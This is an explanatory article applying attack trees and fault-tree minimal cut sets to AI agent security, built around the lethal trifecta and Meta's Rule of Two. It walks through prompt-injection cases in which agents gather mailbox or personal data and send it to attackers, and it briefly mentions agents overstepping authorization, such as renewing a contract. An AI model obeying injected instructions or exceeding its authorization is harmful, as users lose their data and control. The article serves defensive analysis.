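# Attack trees and minimal cut sets for judging which AI agent capability combinations are dangerous

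## What makes a combination of agent capabilities dangerous?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It might search a mailbox, open a web page or run a command, then use the result to choose its next step. Each tool gives the agent a capability, and many capabilities are harmless alone. For example, an assistant can't leak private information if it can read its owner's mail but not send anything, or if it can send mail but has no access to anything private. If an agent can both read its owner's mail and send messages, and strangers can write to it, a stranger may be able to obtain the owner's mail.

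Long before AI agents existed, computer security engineers used attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it, and reliability engineers used fault trees, which do the same for breakdowns. An analyst can use either diagram to find the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the bad outcome. Researchers now apply these methods to AI agents, hoping to list the dangerous combinations of capabilities before an attacker finds them.

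### Agents, tools and sessions

A language model on its own only produces text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, uses "harness" for the software that connects a model to its instructions, its tools and a place to run them. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness calls the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A tool is anything the harness can call this way, such as a mail client, a browser, a payment service or a command line.

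OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent process an invoice. The employee notices an odd detail and asks someone about it. The software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when something is missing, so it may take actions its developers did not anticipate. A programmed workflow limits what conventional software can do, but when assessing an agent, it is safer to assume that any sequence of calls its tools permit could occur.

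A session is the work an agent does with one context window, the running text from which the model produces its output. A hostile web page that enters the window at the start of a session can still affect a tool call at the end of it. A new session starts with a fresh window, but an agent's memory can carry content over from earlier sessions. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes with approval a warning from Google's Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive that malicious content saved to memory could influence an agent's behaviour in later, unrelated interactions.

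### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no other access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

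SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix. As David C explains, the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data.

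Developers use tags to mark which parts of the input are the user's request and which are a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags determine how a model represents the source of a text. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifiers scored passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when everything was tagged as the user's text. This result came from one small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was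 lowest to 70% where it was highest.

So the labels help, but they are not a barrier, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the same verdict on delimiters and written warnings. Could better training turn them into one? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of it can give a guarantee. Part of their argument concerns an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

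P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It equals 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they are identical. A word such as "send" has the same initial vector whoever wrote it, so at that level the two kinds overlap and the error can't be zero. Tool calls depend on deeper states, though, in which the model has already mixed in the context, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. They add a separate argument that finite training can't certify identical behaviour across the unlimited ways of encoding one request. None of this says how often an attack will succeed. The result also exempts systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

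Measured success rates for prompt injection have fallen sharply, at least for the best models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reports that attackers beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. But on *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, 10.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. The success rate on that benchmark was also 10.0% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5.

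The same model thus scores 0%, 2% or 10% depending on who wrote the attacks and how many tries they had, so any single figure is a poor basis for declaring a deployment safe. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. It is safer to assume that some injection will eventually work and to ask what the attacker would gain. David C sets the upper limit at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

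### Four capabilities

What the attacker gains depends on the agent's capabilities. A capability is something a deployment lets the agent do or be exposed to. Four capabilities come up repeatedly.

- Data access means that the agent can read private information or reach sensitive systems. A mail assistant that looks up its owner's flight confirmation has it.
- Untrusted input means that content an attacker may have written reaches the model. An agent that summarises web pages takes in untrusted input all day, and so does one that opens email from strangers.
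- Outbound action covers any act that sends information out of the system or changes something outside it, such as replying to an email or booking a table.
- Code execution means that the agent can run programs, including ones it has just written. Someone who asks for a chart of last year's spending may get it from a short script that the agent wrote and ran.

An action can fall into more than one of these categories. Opening a web page reads data, but it also sends a request to somebody else's server, and the address can carry private data. For this reason, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on agent security, would stop a hypothetical travel assistant from visiting addresses that the assistant has put together itself.

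Code execution can supply the other capabilities on the list. In one of their experiments, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a command line, a local file of secrets and the job of summarising a web page. The command line let the agent both read the file and upload it, so one tool provided data access and outbound action. Code execution adds very little in a sealed environment with no network and no private files, but OpenAI points out that a harness doesn't provide such isolation by itself. An inventory of capabilities therefore has to record what each tool can reach in its actual setting, because this is hard to tell from the tool's name.

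### The Email-Bot attack

Meta illustrates the danger with an invented assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. An attacker sends its owner a spam email containing a hidden instruction, known as an injection. When Email-Bot processes the email, the instruction makes it gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Each stage of the attack depends on a different capability.

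| Stage | Capability needed | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The spam email enters the model's context | Untrusted input | Email-Bot processes mail from trusted senders only, so the instruction never arrives |
| Email-Bot gathers the inbox | Data access | Email-Bot may follow the instruction but finds nothing private to gather |
| Email-Bot sends the contents to the attacker | Outbound action | The message goes nowhere, because Email-Bot can write only to trusted recipients or needs a person's approval |

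Code execution plays no part here. Email-Bot would be just as exposed without it.

Designers usually narrow a capability rather than remove it, and a narrowed capability can widen again. An attacker can take over a trusted friend's account, and Meta concedes that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The claim that Email-Bot "lacks" outbound action is therefore only as reliable as the control that restricts that action.

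The same pattern has worked on a real product. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email was written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and included instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside service. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

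In OpenAI's analysis, such an attack needs a source (a way for the attacker to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Meta counts three ingredients instead of two, and bases its Rule of Two on them. That design rule draws on Willison's earlier "lethal trifecta". The disagreement over the count is weak evidence that the dangerous combinations are less obvious than they look in the Email-Bot story.

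### The question, stated exactly

Whether a set of capabilities is dangerous depends on the deployment and the harm being considered. A deployment consists of an agent, its tools, the people who can put text in front of it and the controls around it. One example of a harm is that the contents of the inbox reach a stranger. A set of capabilities suffices for a harm if an agent in that deployment with only those capabilities could cause it, even if the attack works only one time in five hundred. A sufficient set is a minimal unsafe capability set if removing any single capability makes it insufficient. For Email-Bot and the stolen inbox, data access, untrusted input and outbound action together form such a set.

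Which capability sets are the minimal unsafe ones for a given deployment and harm, and can a method find all of them?

Which capabilities are dangerous together depends on the harm. Meta mentions that the same kind of injection could make Email-Bot send phishing messages to its owner's friends. That attack requires untrusted input and outbound action, but not the contents of the inbox. It also requires data access if the owner's address book counts as private data, and careful analysts could disagree about whether it does.

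If adding a capability never blocks an attack, an analyst can use the minimal unsafe sets to identify all the others, because a set is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal one. Any unsafe set can be reduced to a minimal one by removing capabilities it doesn't need to stay unsafe, one at a time, until every remaining capability is necessary. Four capabilities give only 16 combinations, but an agent with 20 separate tools has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is too many to review one by one. The list of minimal sets may be much shorter, though this is not guaranteed. The assumption that adding a capability never blocks an attack is reasonable for capabilities like reading and sending. It would fail for a tool that asks the owner's permission, which is better treated as a control.

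Minimal sets also show where to intervene, because removing any one member breaks the set. Other sets may still lead to the same harm. If Email-Bot can also open web addresses it writes itself, blocking its outgoing mail leaves that route open. A designer who breaks every set on an incomplete list may end up with an unsafe deployment that looks safe, so the list needs to include every minimal set.

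### Attackers and mistakes

Agents can do harm without an attacker. Google's engineers, in the paper that Willison discusses, imagine a user who asks an agent to email Mike about a project. The agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him sensitive information. The harm is much like Email-Bot's, but data access and outbound action are enough to cause it. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a contract.

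Blocking untrusted input doesn't prevent errors like these, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats its rule doesn't cover. One of its examples of a compliant agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems, can change some production systems, and works with as little human approval as possible. The agent complies because it takes in only filtered, trusted data, but an ordinary bug in its code could still do a lot of damage.

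A minimal set is defined the same way for mistakes and attacks, but it supports different conclusions about how likely each is. A company can estimate from experience how often an agent makes a given mistake. An agent would hardly ever email a whole inbox to a stranger by accident, but an attacker can write input to make it do so and keep rewriting that input until it works.

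## How does an attack tree yield the smallest sets of steps that suffice for an attack?

Anyone who reads through the Email-Bot attack can pick out the three capabilities it depends on, but a deployment with 20 tools and several possible harms needs a procedure such as an attack tree. The analyst breaks the attacker's goal down into basic steps, then uses simple logic to find every smallest set of steps that would achieve it. Most of the judgement and room for error lies in drawing the tree, because the logic itself is exact.

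### Fault trees and attack trees

Attack trees came after fault trees, which engineers at Bell Labs introduced in 1961 to study ballistic missiles, according to *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021). A fault tree starts from a breakdown, such as a burst tank, and works down to the component failures that could cause it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still described that book as the leading technical source on the subject.

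Security analysts took up the idea in 1991, when a researcher named Weiss introduced "threat logic trees". The name "attack tree" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who explained the method to programmers in a short magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999).

The root at the top of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and the leaves at the bottom are steps the analyst doesn't break down any further. Everything between is a subgoal. The root and each subgoal have a gate, which determines how the branches below it combine. An OR gate succeeds if any one of its branches succeeds, and an AND gate succeeds only if they all do. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give the example of a thief who wants a PIN and can either steal the notebook that contains it or intercept the victim's transactions and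 break their weak encryption. The root is an OR gate, and the second option is an AND gate with two leaves.

Some trees also have a sequential AND gate, whose branches must all succeed in order from left to right. In another example from the same paper, a lucky pickpocket walks next to the victim, and then a car crash provides a distraction. The crash doesn't help if it happens before the pickpocket gets there. For a pickpocket with fast enough fingers, the order doesn't matter, so an ordinary AND gate is enough.

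Analysts differ about what a leaf is. Schneier called leaves "different ways of achieving that goal", while Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat each leaf as an indivisible action by the attacker. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) discusses these competing interpretations. The same logic applies to both, since it only requires that a leaf either happens or doesn't. The choice matters more when the leaves are an agent's capabilities, because an agent can have a capability that an attacker has no way to use.

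### Opening the safe

Schneier's main example is a tree for a burglar who wants to open a safe. He had already outlined the same tree in a patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998). Here is the tree with a letter for each leaf.

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down: W
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR)
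      - Bribe them: B
      - Blackmail them: M
      - Threaten them: T
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to a conversation: L
        - Get someone to state the combination: S
  - Pick the lock: P
  - Cut the safe open: C
  - Get the installer to install it improperly: I

To turn the tree into a formula, write one equation for each gate. Fault-tree analysts use + for OR and a dot for AND.

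Open = Learn + P + C + I

Learn = W + Get

Get = B + M + T + Eavesdrop

Eavesdrop = L·S

Now start with the top equation and replace each subgoal with its own equation until only leaves remain. "Learn" becomes W + Get, "Get" becomes four alternatives, and "Eavesdrop" becomes L·S:

Open = W + B + M + T + L·S + P + C + I

Each term in the sum is a set of steps that opens the safe. Finally, the analyst drops any set that contains another one, because its extra steps are unnecessary. No set here contains another, so the tree has eight minimal attack sets. Seven are single steps, and the eighth is the pair of listening and getting someone to state the combination.

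Every successful attack in the tree includes at least one of those eight sets. The nine leaves can be combined in 2⁹ = 512 ways, counting the one with no steps, and 509 of them open the safe. The three that fail are doing nothing, only listening, and only getting someone to state the combination. A burglar who cuts the safe open and also picks the lock succeeds, but {C, P} isn't minimal, because either step alone is enough.

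### When a leaf appears twice

The safe example was easy because each leaf occurs in only one place in the tree. When a leaf occurs in several places, the expansion can produce sets that contain other sets, and the analyst has to remove the larger ones.

Schneier's patent has an example of a non-minimal set in its attack tree for reading an email encrypted with the program PGP. In one branch, the attacker steals the recipient's private key file and then decrypts it, which they could do by breaking a cipher called IDEA. In another branch, the attacker breaks IDEA to get the key to the message itself, without needing the file. Expanding the tree therefore gives both {steal the key file, break IDEA} and {break IDEA}. The first set isn't minimal because it contains the second.

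The *Fault Tree Handbook* works through the algebra on a small tree that it then interprets as a water supply. Water reaches a reactor through a valve, and either of two pumps can drive it. Let V mean that the valve fails closed, and let X and Y mean that pump 1 and pump 2 fail. After some substitution, the tree for "no water" becomes

No water = (X + Y + V)·(V + X·Y)

Multiplying out the brackets gives six products. A failure that appears twice in a product counts once.

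| Product | Simplified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X·V | X·V | Drop, because it contains V |
| X·X·Y | X·Y | Keep |
| Y·V | Y·V | Drop, because it contains V |
| Y·X·Y | X·Y | Drop, because it is a duplicate |
| V·V | V | Keep |
| V·X·Y | X·Y·V | Drop, because it contains V |

This leaves V + X·Y, which means the water stops if the valve fails or both pumps fail. The same procedure works on systems where the answer is less obvious than it was here. An analyst can also work from the bottom up, which takes more work but gives the minimal sets for every subgoal. Two people who draw the same system differently will get the same minimal sets if their trees are logically equivalent.

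### The cheapest way in

A burglar probably cares which of the eight attacks is cheapest. Schneier's patent gives each leaf an invented cost and marks which steps require special equipment. The cost of a set is the sum of its steps' costs.

| Minimal attack set | Cost | Special equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the safe open | $10,000 | Yes |
| Threaten someone | $20,000 | No |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 | Yes |
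| Bribe someone | $60,000 | No |
| Listen, and get someone to state the combination | $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000 | Yes |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 | No |
| Blackmail someone | $100,000 | No |
| Get the installer to install it improperly | $100,000 | No |

Cutting the safe open is the cheapest attack. The analyst can find this without listing any sets by working up the tree, giving each AND gate the total cost of its branches and each OR gate the cost of its cheapest branch. Eavesdropping costs $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from someone is a threat, at $20,000, which is also the cheapest way to learn the combination by any means. The branches at the root cost $20,000, $30,000, $10,000 and $100,000, so the root gets the $10,000 cost of cutting.

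In the 1999 article, the costs of bribes and threats are reversed, with a bribe at $20,000 and threats apparently at $60,000. The article uses these numbers to test a countermeasure. If the burglar has no special equipment and the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000 because the burglar switches to threats. Spending more to prevent bribery would then achieve nothing unless the owner also dealt with the threats.

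Schneier draws a similar conclusion about PGP. An attacker could record what the victim typed more easily than break the encryption, yet people worried about the length of the encryption keys. A rough ranking of the attacks by cost is enough to show that longer keys would protect a part of the system that attackers had little reason to attack.

### Blocking sets, and a confusing name

If the defender prevents only the cheapest attack, cutting the safe open, threats still work at the higher price of $20,000. To stop the burglar altogether, the defender must remove a blocking set, which is a set of leaves that includes at least one member of every minimal attack set.

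For the safe, that means stopping all seven single steps and at least one of the two eavesdropping steps, so there are two minimal blocking sets of eight leaves each. Email-Bot's owner has a much easier job if the attack in the previous section is the only route to the harm, because removing any one of the bot's three capabilities would be enough. The *Fault Tree Handbook* recommends designing systems with AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible, so that no single failure can cause the disaster.

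Swapping the AND and OR gates and replacing each event with its absence gives the blocking sets. The formula for no water, V + X·Y, becomes "not V, and either not X or not Y". The water keeps flowing if the valve is open and pump 1 runs, or if the valve is open and pump 2 runs. Reliability engineers call these blocking sets minimal path sets.

Minimal attack sets are called "minimal cut sets". A cut set is a set of events sufficient for the bad outcome at the top of the tree. The name could seriously mislead a reader from security, who might take it to mean the steps a defender should cut. It makes more sense for a water supply, where the failures in a cut set cut off the water. In an attack tree, a defender who removes every member of one cut set has defeated that attack and possibly no others.

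The *Fault Tree Handbook* has a larger example in which the two kinds of set look quite different. A pump fills a pressure tank. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should shut everything down if the switch fails. The tree for a burst tank has five minimal cut sets. Two are single failures, one of the tank itself and the other of K2, a relay that supplies power to the pump. Each of the other three combines a failed pressure switch with one fault in the timer, a second relay or the starting switch. Preventing failures of the tank, K2 and the pressure switch would therefore block all five.

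Students often got this exercise wrong by jumping straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch. They left out K2, which accounts for 86% of the estimated probability of a rupture, and correct algebra could not have restored it. The handbook recommends asking only for the immediate cause at each step down the tree, which makes it harder to skip a component.

### What an attack tree means

Schneier's article didn't define precisely what an attack tree means, and Mantel and Probst (2019) report that researchers criticised it for this. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) supplied a definition in which a tree stands for a set of attacks, called an attack suite, and each attack is a collection of leaves. Three rules determine the suite.

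- A leaf gives one attack, which consists of that leaf.
- An OR gate gives all the attacks from all its branches.
- An AND gate gives every combination of one attack from each branch.

Mauw and Oostdijk regard subgoals as a trace of how the analyst organised the problem, so they treat two trees with the same attack suite as equivalent. They give two rewriting rules that remove the subgoals, flattening any tree until every attack hangs directly from the root. The process always ends, and the order in which the analyst applies the rules doesn't change the result. Their tree for getting a free lunch flattens into six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window. A flattened tree can still contain attacks with unnecessary steps, so anyone who wants minimal sets has to remove those separately.

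Mauw and Oostdijk let a step occur more than once in an attack, which can affect the attack's cost. Suppose that a goal requires a or b, and also requires b or c. An attacker who chooses b both times may have to pay twice if b is a bribe for a particular favour, but pays only once if b is a key that opens two doors. Capabilities seem more like the key, since an agent that has a browser for one purpose still has it for the next, so ordinary sets without repeats suit them better.

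The definition also exposed a flaw in one natural way of calculating the total cost of defence. Suppose a goal requires a and either b or c, so the two attacks are {a, b} and {a, c}. Preventing a costs 2, and preventing b or c costs 3 each. Adding up the cheapest defence against each attack gives 2 + 2 = 4. Working up the tree gives 2, because the defender can either prevent both b and c for 6 or prevent a for 2, and chooses the cheaper option. Mauw and Oostdijk conclude that this kind of cost can't be calculated reliably from the bottom up. In this example, though, the bottom-up answer is the useful one, because preventing a once defeats both attacks and the sum counts its cost twice. A defender should compare the total costs of whole blocking sets instead of adding up a separate cost for each attack.

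### When an extra step spoils the attack

As with capabilities, the minimal sets determine every set of steps that suffices only if adding a step never blocks an attack. Reliability engineers call a tree with this property coherent. Every tree built only from AND and OR gates has it, because a satisfied gate of either type stays satisfied when more steps are completed.

Real attacks aren't always coherent, because an extra step can make an attack fail. A burglar who tries bribery first may alert the owner, who then posts a guard and stops an attack that would have worked without the bribe. An ordinary attack tree can't represent this. Attack–defence trees, one of the extensions that Budde and colleagues survey, add separate nodes for countermeasures that can reverse a success. Assuming coherence is usually the cautious choice for a defender who only wants to know what could go wrong, since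 the analysis then includes attacks that a clumsy attacker would spoil.

With sequential AND gates, adding a step can make a successful attack fail even without a defender. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example in which the attacker succeeds by doing a and then c. Adding b makes the attack fail because b belongs to both branches of the gate, so the first branch no longer finishes before the second begins. When this can happen, a list of minimal attacks doesn't fully describe the tree. Sequential gates don't cause this problem if the branches of each gate share no leaves.

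### Why the list can become enormous

Suppose a burglar must open ten locked doors, each by stealing its key or forcing its lock. The tree needs only an AND gate at the top, ten OR gates and 20 leaves. But the burglar has two choices at every door, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal attack sets, and each further door doubles the total. The number of sets can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the tree, and when it does, no algorithm can list them all quickly because the list is too long.

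Budde and colleagues note that fault-tree analysts sometimes deal with this by computing only the sets below a certain size. The shortcut is reasonable for equipment, because ten independent parts seldom fail at the same time. It is more dangerous in security, because a patient attacker can carry out ten steps deliberately, and if each step is easy, the long attack may be the most likely.

An analyst can often avoid listing every set. The cheapest route down the corridor uses the cheaper option at each door, so the bottom-up calculation visits 31 nodes instead of comparing 1,024 sets. Even a tree with very many possible attacks can have few minimal defences. Here, a defender can stop every attack by blocking both options at any one door, so there are only ten minimal blocking sets, each with two leaves.

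### Shared leaves and decision diagrams

The bottom-up calculation is fast, but it can give the wrong answer when branches share a leaf. In an example from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, the goal requires a or b, and also b or c. The costs are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. The bottom-up calculation assigns a cost of 2 to each OR gate and adds them to get 4 for the AND gate at the root. But b satisfies both OR gates, so if the attacker has to do it only once, the true minimum is 2.

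The same part often appears in several places in an attack tree. In Schneier's tree for a university payment card, keeping a card off the list of blocked cards is a subgoal in three places. An agent's command line can also serve several parts of an attack, as in the experiment where the agent used it both to read the secrets and to upload them.

The general problem becomes much harder when branches can share leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Some measures avoid this difficulty. For example, counting a step twice doesn't change the lowest skill level an attacker needs, because repeating a step takes no more skill than doing it once.

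For other measures, the researchers use a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions, one for each leaf, always in the same order. In the example above, the first question is whether the attacker does b.

1. If the attacker does b, the attack succeeds.
2. If not, the next question is whether the attacker does a. Without a, the attack fails.
3. If the attacker does a, the last question is whether the attacker also does c. With c the attack succeeds, and without it the attack fails.

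Two paths lead to success, and their "yes" answers give the minimal attack sets {b} and {a, c}. In larger diagrams, the successful paths still give every minimal set, but some paths include unnecessary steps, so the analyst has to check for sets that contain others.

The diagram also gives the right minimum cost. An algorithm assigns a cost of 0 to success and an infinite cost to failure. Working back from the last question, it takes the lower of two costs at each one: the cost of continuing after "no", or the cost of continuing after "yes" plus the cost of the step. Here c costs 4, a and c together cost 7, and at the first question the algorithm compares 7 with 2 and returns 2. It can't count b twice, because b appears at most once on any path. The diagram also gives the second-lowest cost, 7 for {a, c}, which is useful to a defender who plans to remove b.

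This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. In the worst case the diagram is exponentially large, so the method doesn't get around the NP-hardness result, but in practice diagrams for attack trees are often small. A good order of questions helps a great deal, but finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. They can also solve a branch separately if it shares no leaves with the rest of the tree. The researchers left open how to efficiently analyze trees with both shared leaves and sequential gates.

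The method assumes that unnecessary steps never improve the result, which is true when looking for the cheapest attack but not the most damaging one. A burglar who empties the safe and also blackmails the owner does more harm than one who only empties it, but a list of minimal sets omits the combined attack.

### Failures happen, attacks are chosen

In his patent, Schneier described reliability as security with "entropy as the attacker" and suggested that the analysis could be exactly the same. Budde and colleagues agree on the minimal sets, which are the same for a fault tree and an attack tree with the same AND and OR gates. An algorithm for one kind of tree therefore works on the other. The two methods differ when analysts attach numbers.

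Fault-tree analysts usually estimate the probability that the failure happens by any route. For the pressure tank, they multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add the results, which gives about 3.5 in 100,000. Engineers can estimate how often relays fail because they have observed many failures. Attack-tree analysts more often estimate the probability of the single most promising attack, assuming an attacker will choose it instead of trying everything.

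Budde and colleagues show a small tree that yields a probability of 0.35 as an attack tree and 0.455 as a fault tree. An AND gate produces both figures if one branch has a probability of 0.7 and the other is an OR gate with branches of 0.5 and 0.3. In the attack tree, the attacker takes the more likely branch of the OR gate, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the fault tree, the branches fail independently, so at least one branch of the OR gate fails with probability 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.65, which gives 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

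Time is also calculated differently for failures and attacks. Components wear out in parallel, so according to Budde and colleagues, the expected time until all the parts under an AND gate have failed is the longest of their individual times. A lone burglar who has to disable the alarm and then quiet the dog needs the sum of the two times.

Basic attack steps are unlikely to have stable probabilities. Schneier's patent separates the chance that an attack works from the chance that someone tries it, and his invented figures for cutting the safe open are 80% and 30%. A burglar who learns that cutting usually works will try it more often, so the second figure depends on the first. With prompt injection, even the chance of success depends on how many times the attacker tries, as the gap between single and repeated attempts on Claude Opus 5 showed.

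Multiplying probabilities under an AND gate also requires the steps to be independent. The *Fault Tree Handbook* warns that the product can be far too low when they aren't. If B always follows A, the probability of both is the probability of A. Email-Bot is close to that case, because an injected instruction that controls the assistant can make it both gather the inbox and send it. An analyst who gave each of the three stages a probability of one in a hundred and multiplied them would get one in a million, when the real figure might be closer to one in a hundred.

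## Do the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two name the right combinations?

Neither of the two best-known lists of dangerous agent capabilities comes from an attack tree. Willison published the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, and Meta published its Rule of Two that October. Each names three capabilities and is short enough for a developer to remember. An analyst can still treat them as claims about minimal unsafe sets and look for counterexamples, such as an agent that is safe with all three capabilities or one that does harm with only some of them.

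### Two lists of three

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into finding private data and sending it out, and he lists 17 cases in commercial products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. He counts any tool that can request a web address, even just to load an image, as able to communicate externally, along with any tool that can give the user a link to click.

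Willison's list is about data theft and nothing else. Meta's definitions are wider in two places.

| Capability | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Text or images an attacker controls | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Data access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Outbound action | Communicating in a way that could leak data | Communicating externally or changing state |
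| Code execution | Not listed | Not listed |

Changing state covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Code execution counts only through what the code can reach.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three needs supervision from a person or some other reliable check.

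For theft, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two give the same minimal unsafe set, the one behind the Email-Bot attack. But the Rule of Two permits any two of its properties, which implies that no pair is enough to cause any of the worst consequences of prompt injection, not only theft. This claim is much stronger than Willison's, and a single pair that allowed one of those consequences would refute it.

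Meta adapted the rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's version, *The Rule Of 2*, dates from 2019, as Willison notes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). It allows programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve a feature with all three, according to an older version of the rule.

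The analogy is loose. A browser programmer can make hostile input less dangerous by switching to a language that prevents memory errors, but no agent developer can switch to a model that never follows injected instructions. Meta's list has no counterpart to the programming language. Instead it lists data access and outbound action, both of which a browser engineer would probably call privilege. This overlap makes the properties hard to count, which became a problem soon after Meta published the rule.

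### What each design gives up

Meta's fix for Email-Bot is to restrict any one of its three capabilities, for example by letting it write only to trusted recipients. Each restriction makes the bot less useful, and without access to the inbox it could do little of an email assistant's job. Meta then applies the rule to three other invented agents.

| Agent | What it keeps | What it gives up | How |
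|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web searches, and the private details it needs for bookings | Free outbound action | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses that come from trusted sources |
| Browsing researcher | Untrusted web pages, and the freedom to fill in forms and send requests anywhere | Data access | The browser runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request |
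| Internal coder | Access to some production systems, and the power to change them | Untrusted input | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data, and people review anything it blocks by mistake |

Developers have tried versions of two of these repairs in real products, and both left a way to leak data, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026). Anthropic restricted the web tool in its Claude chat assistant much as Meta restricts the travel assistant, so that it could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, which let Ayush Paul extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed this loophole. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send email without approval to its own user, a seemingly trustworthy recipient, but a prompt-injected agent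 could write a message that leaked data when the user opened it.

OpenAI restricts the same capability more bluntly with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, available since June 2026. The mode limits outbound network requests but doesn't block injections, so hidden instructions can still distort an answer. Willison likes it because the limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement, and because outbound communication is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's head of security says the mode is for people at elevated risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect everyone else from a determined data thief.

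Meta also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. The agent might search the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains that access. An instruction injected during the search may still be in the context window and could direct the agent to internal data, but the agent couldn't send that data out. The agent has each of the three properties at some point in the session, so anyone judging the design only by a list of its capabilities would wrongly reject it.

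A security researcher who annotated Meta's post wondered whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. The researcher guessed that it doesn't, but thought it would need to for agents with a persistent scratch pad. An injection saved in the scratch pad could persist into a later session, when the agent has a different pair of properties.

### When two are enough

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covered harms that his trifecta left out. But he objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state, a pair that can do harm without access to private data. He added that making an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

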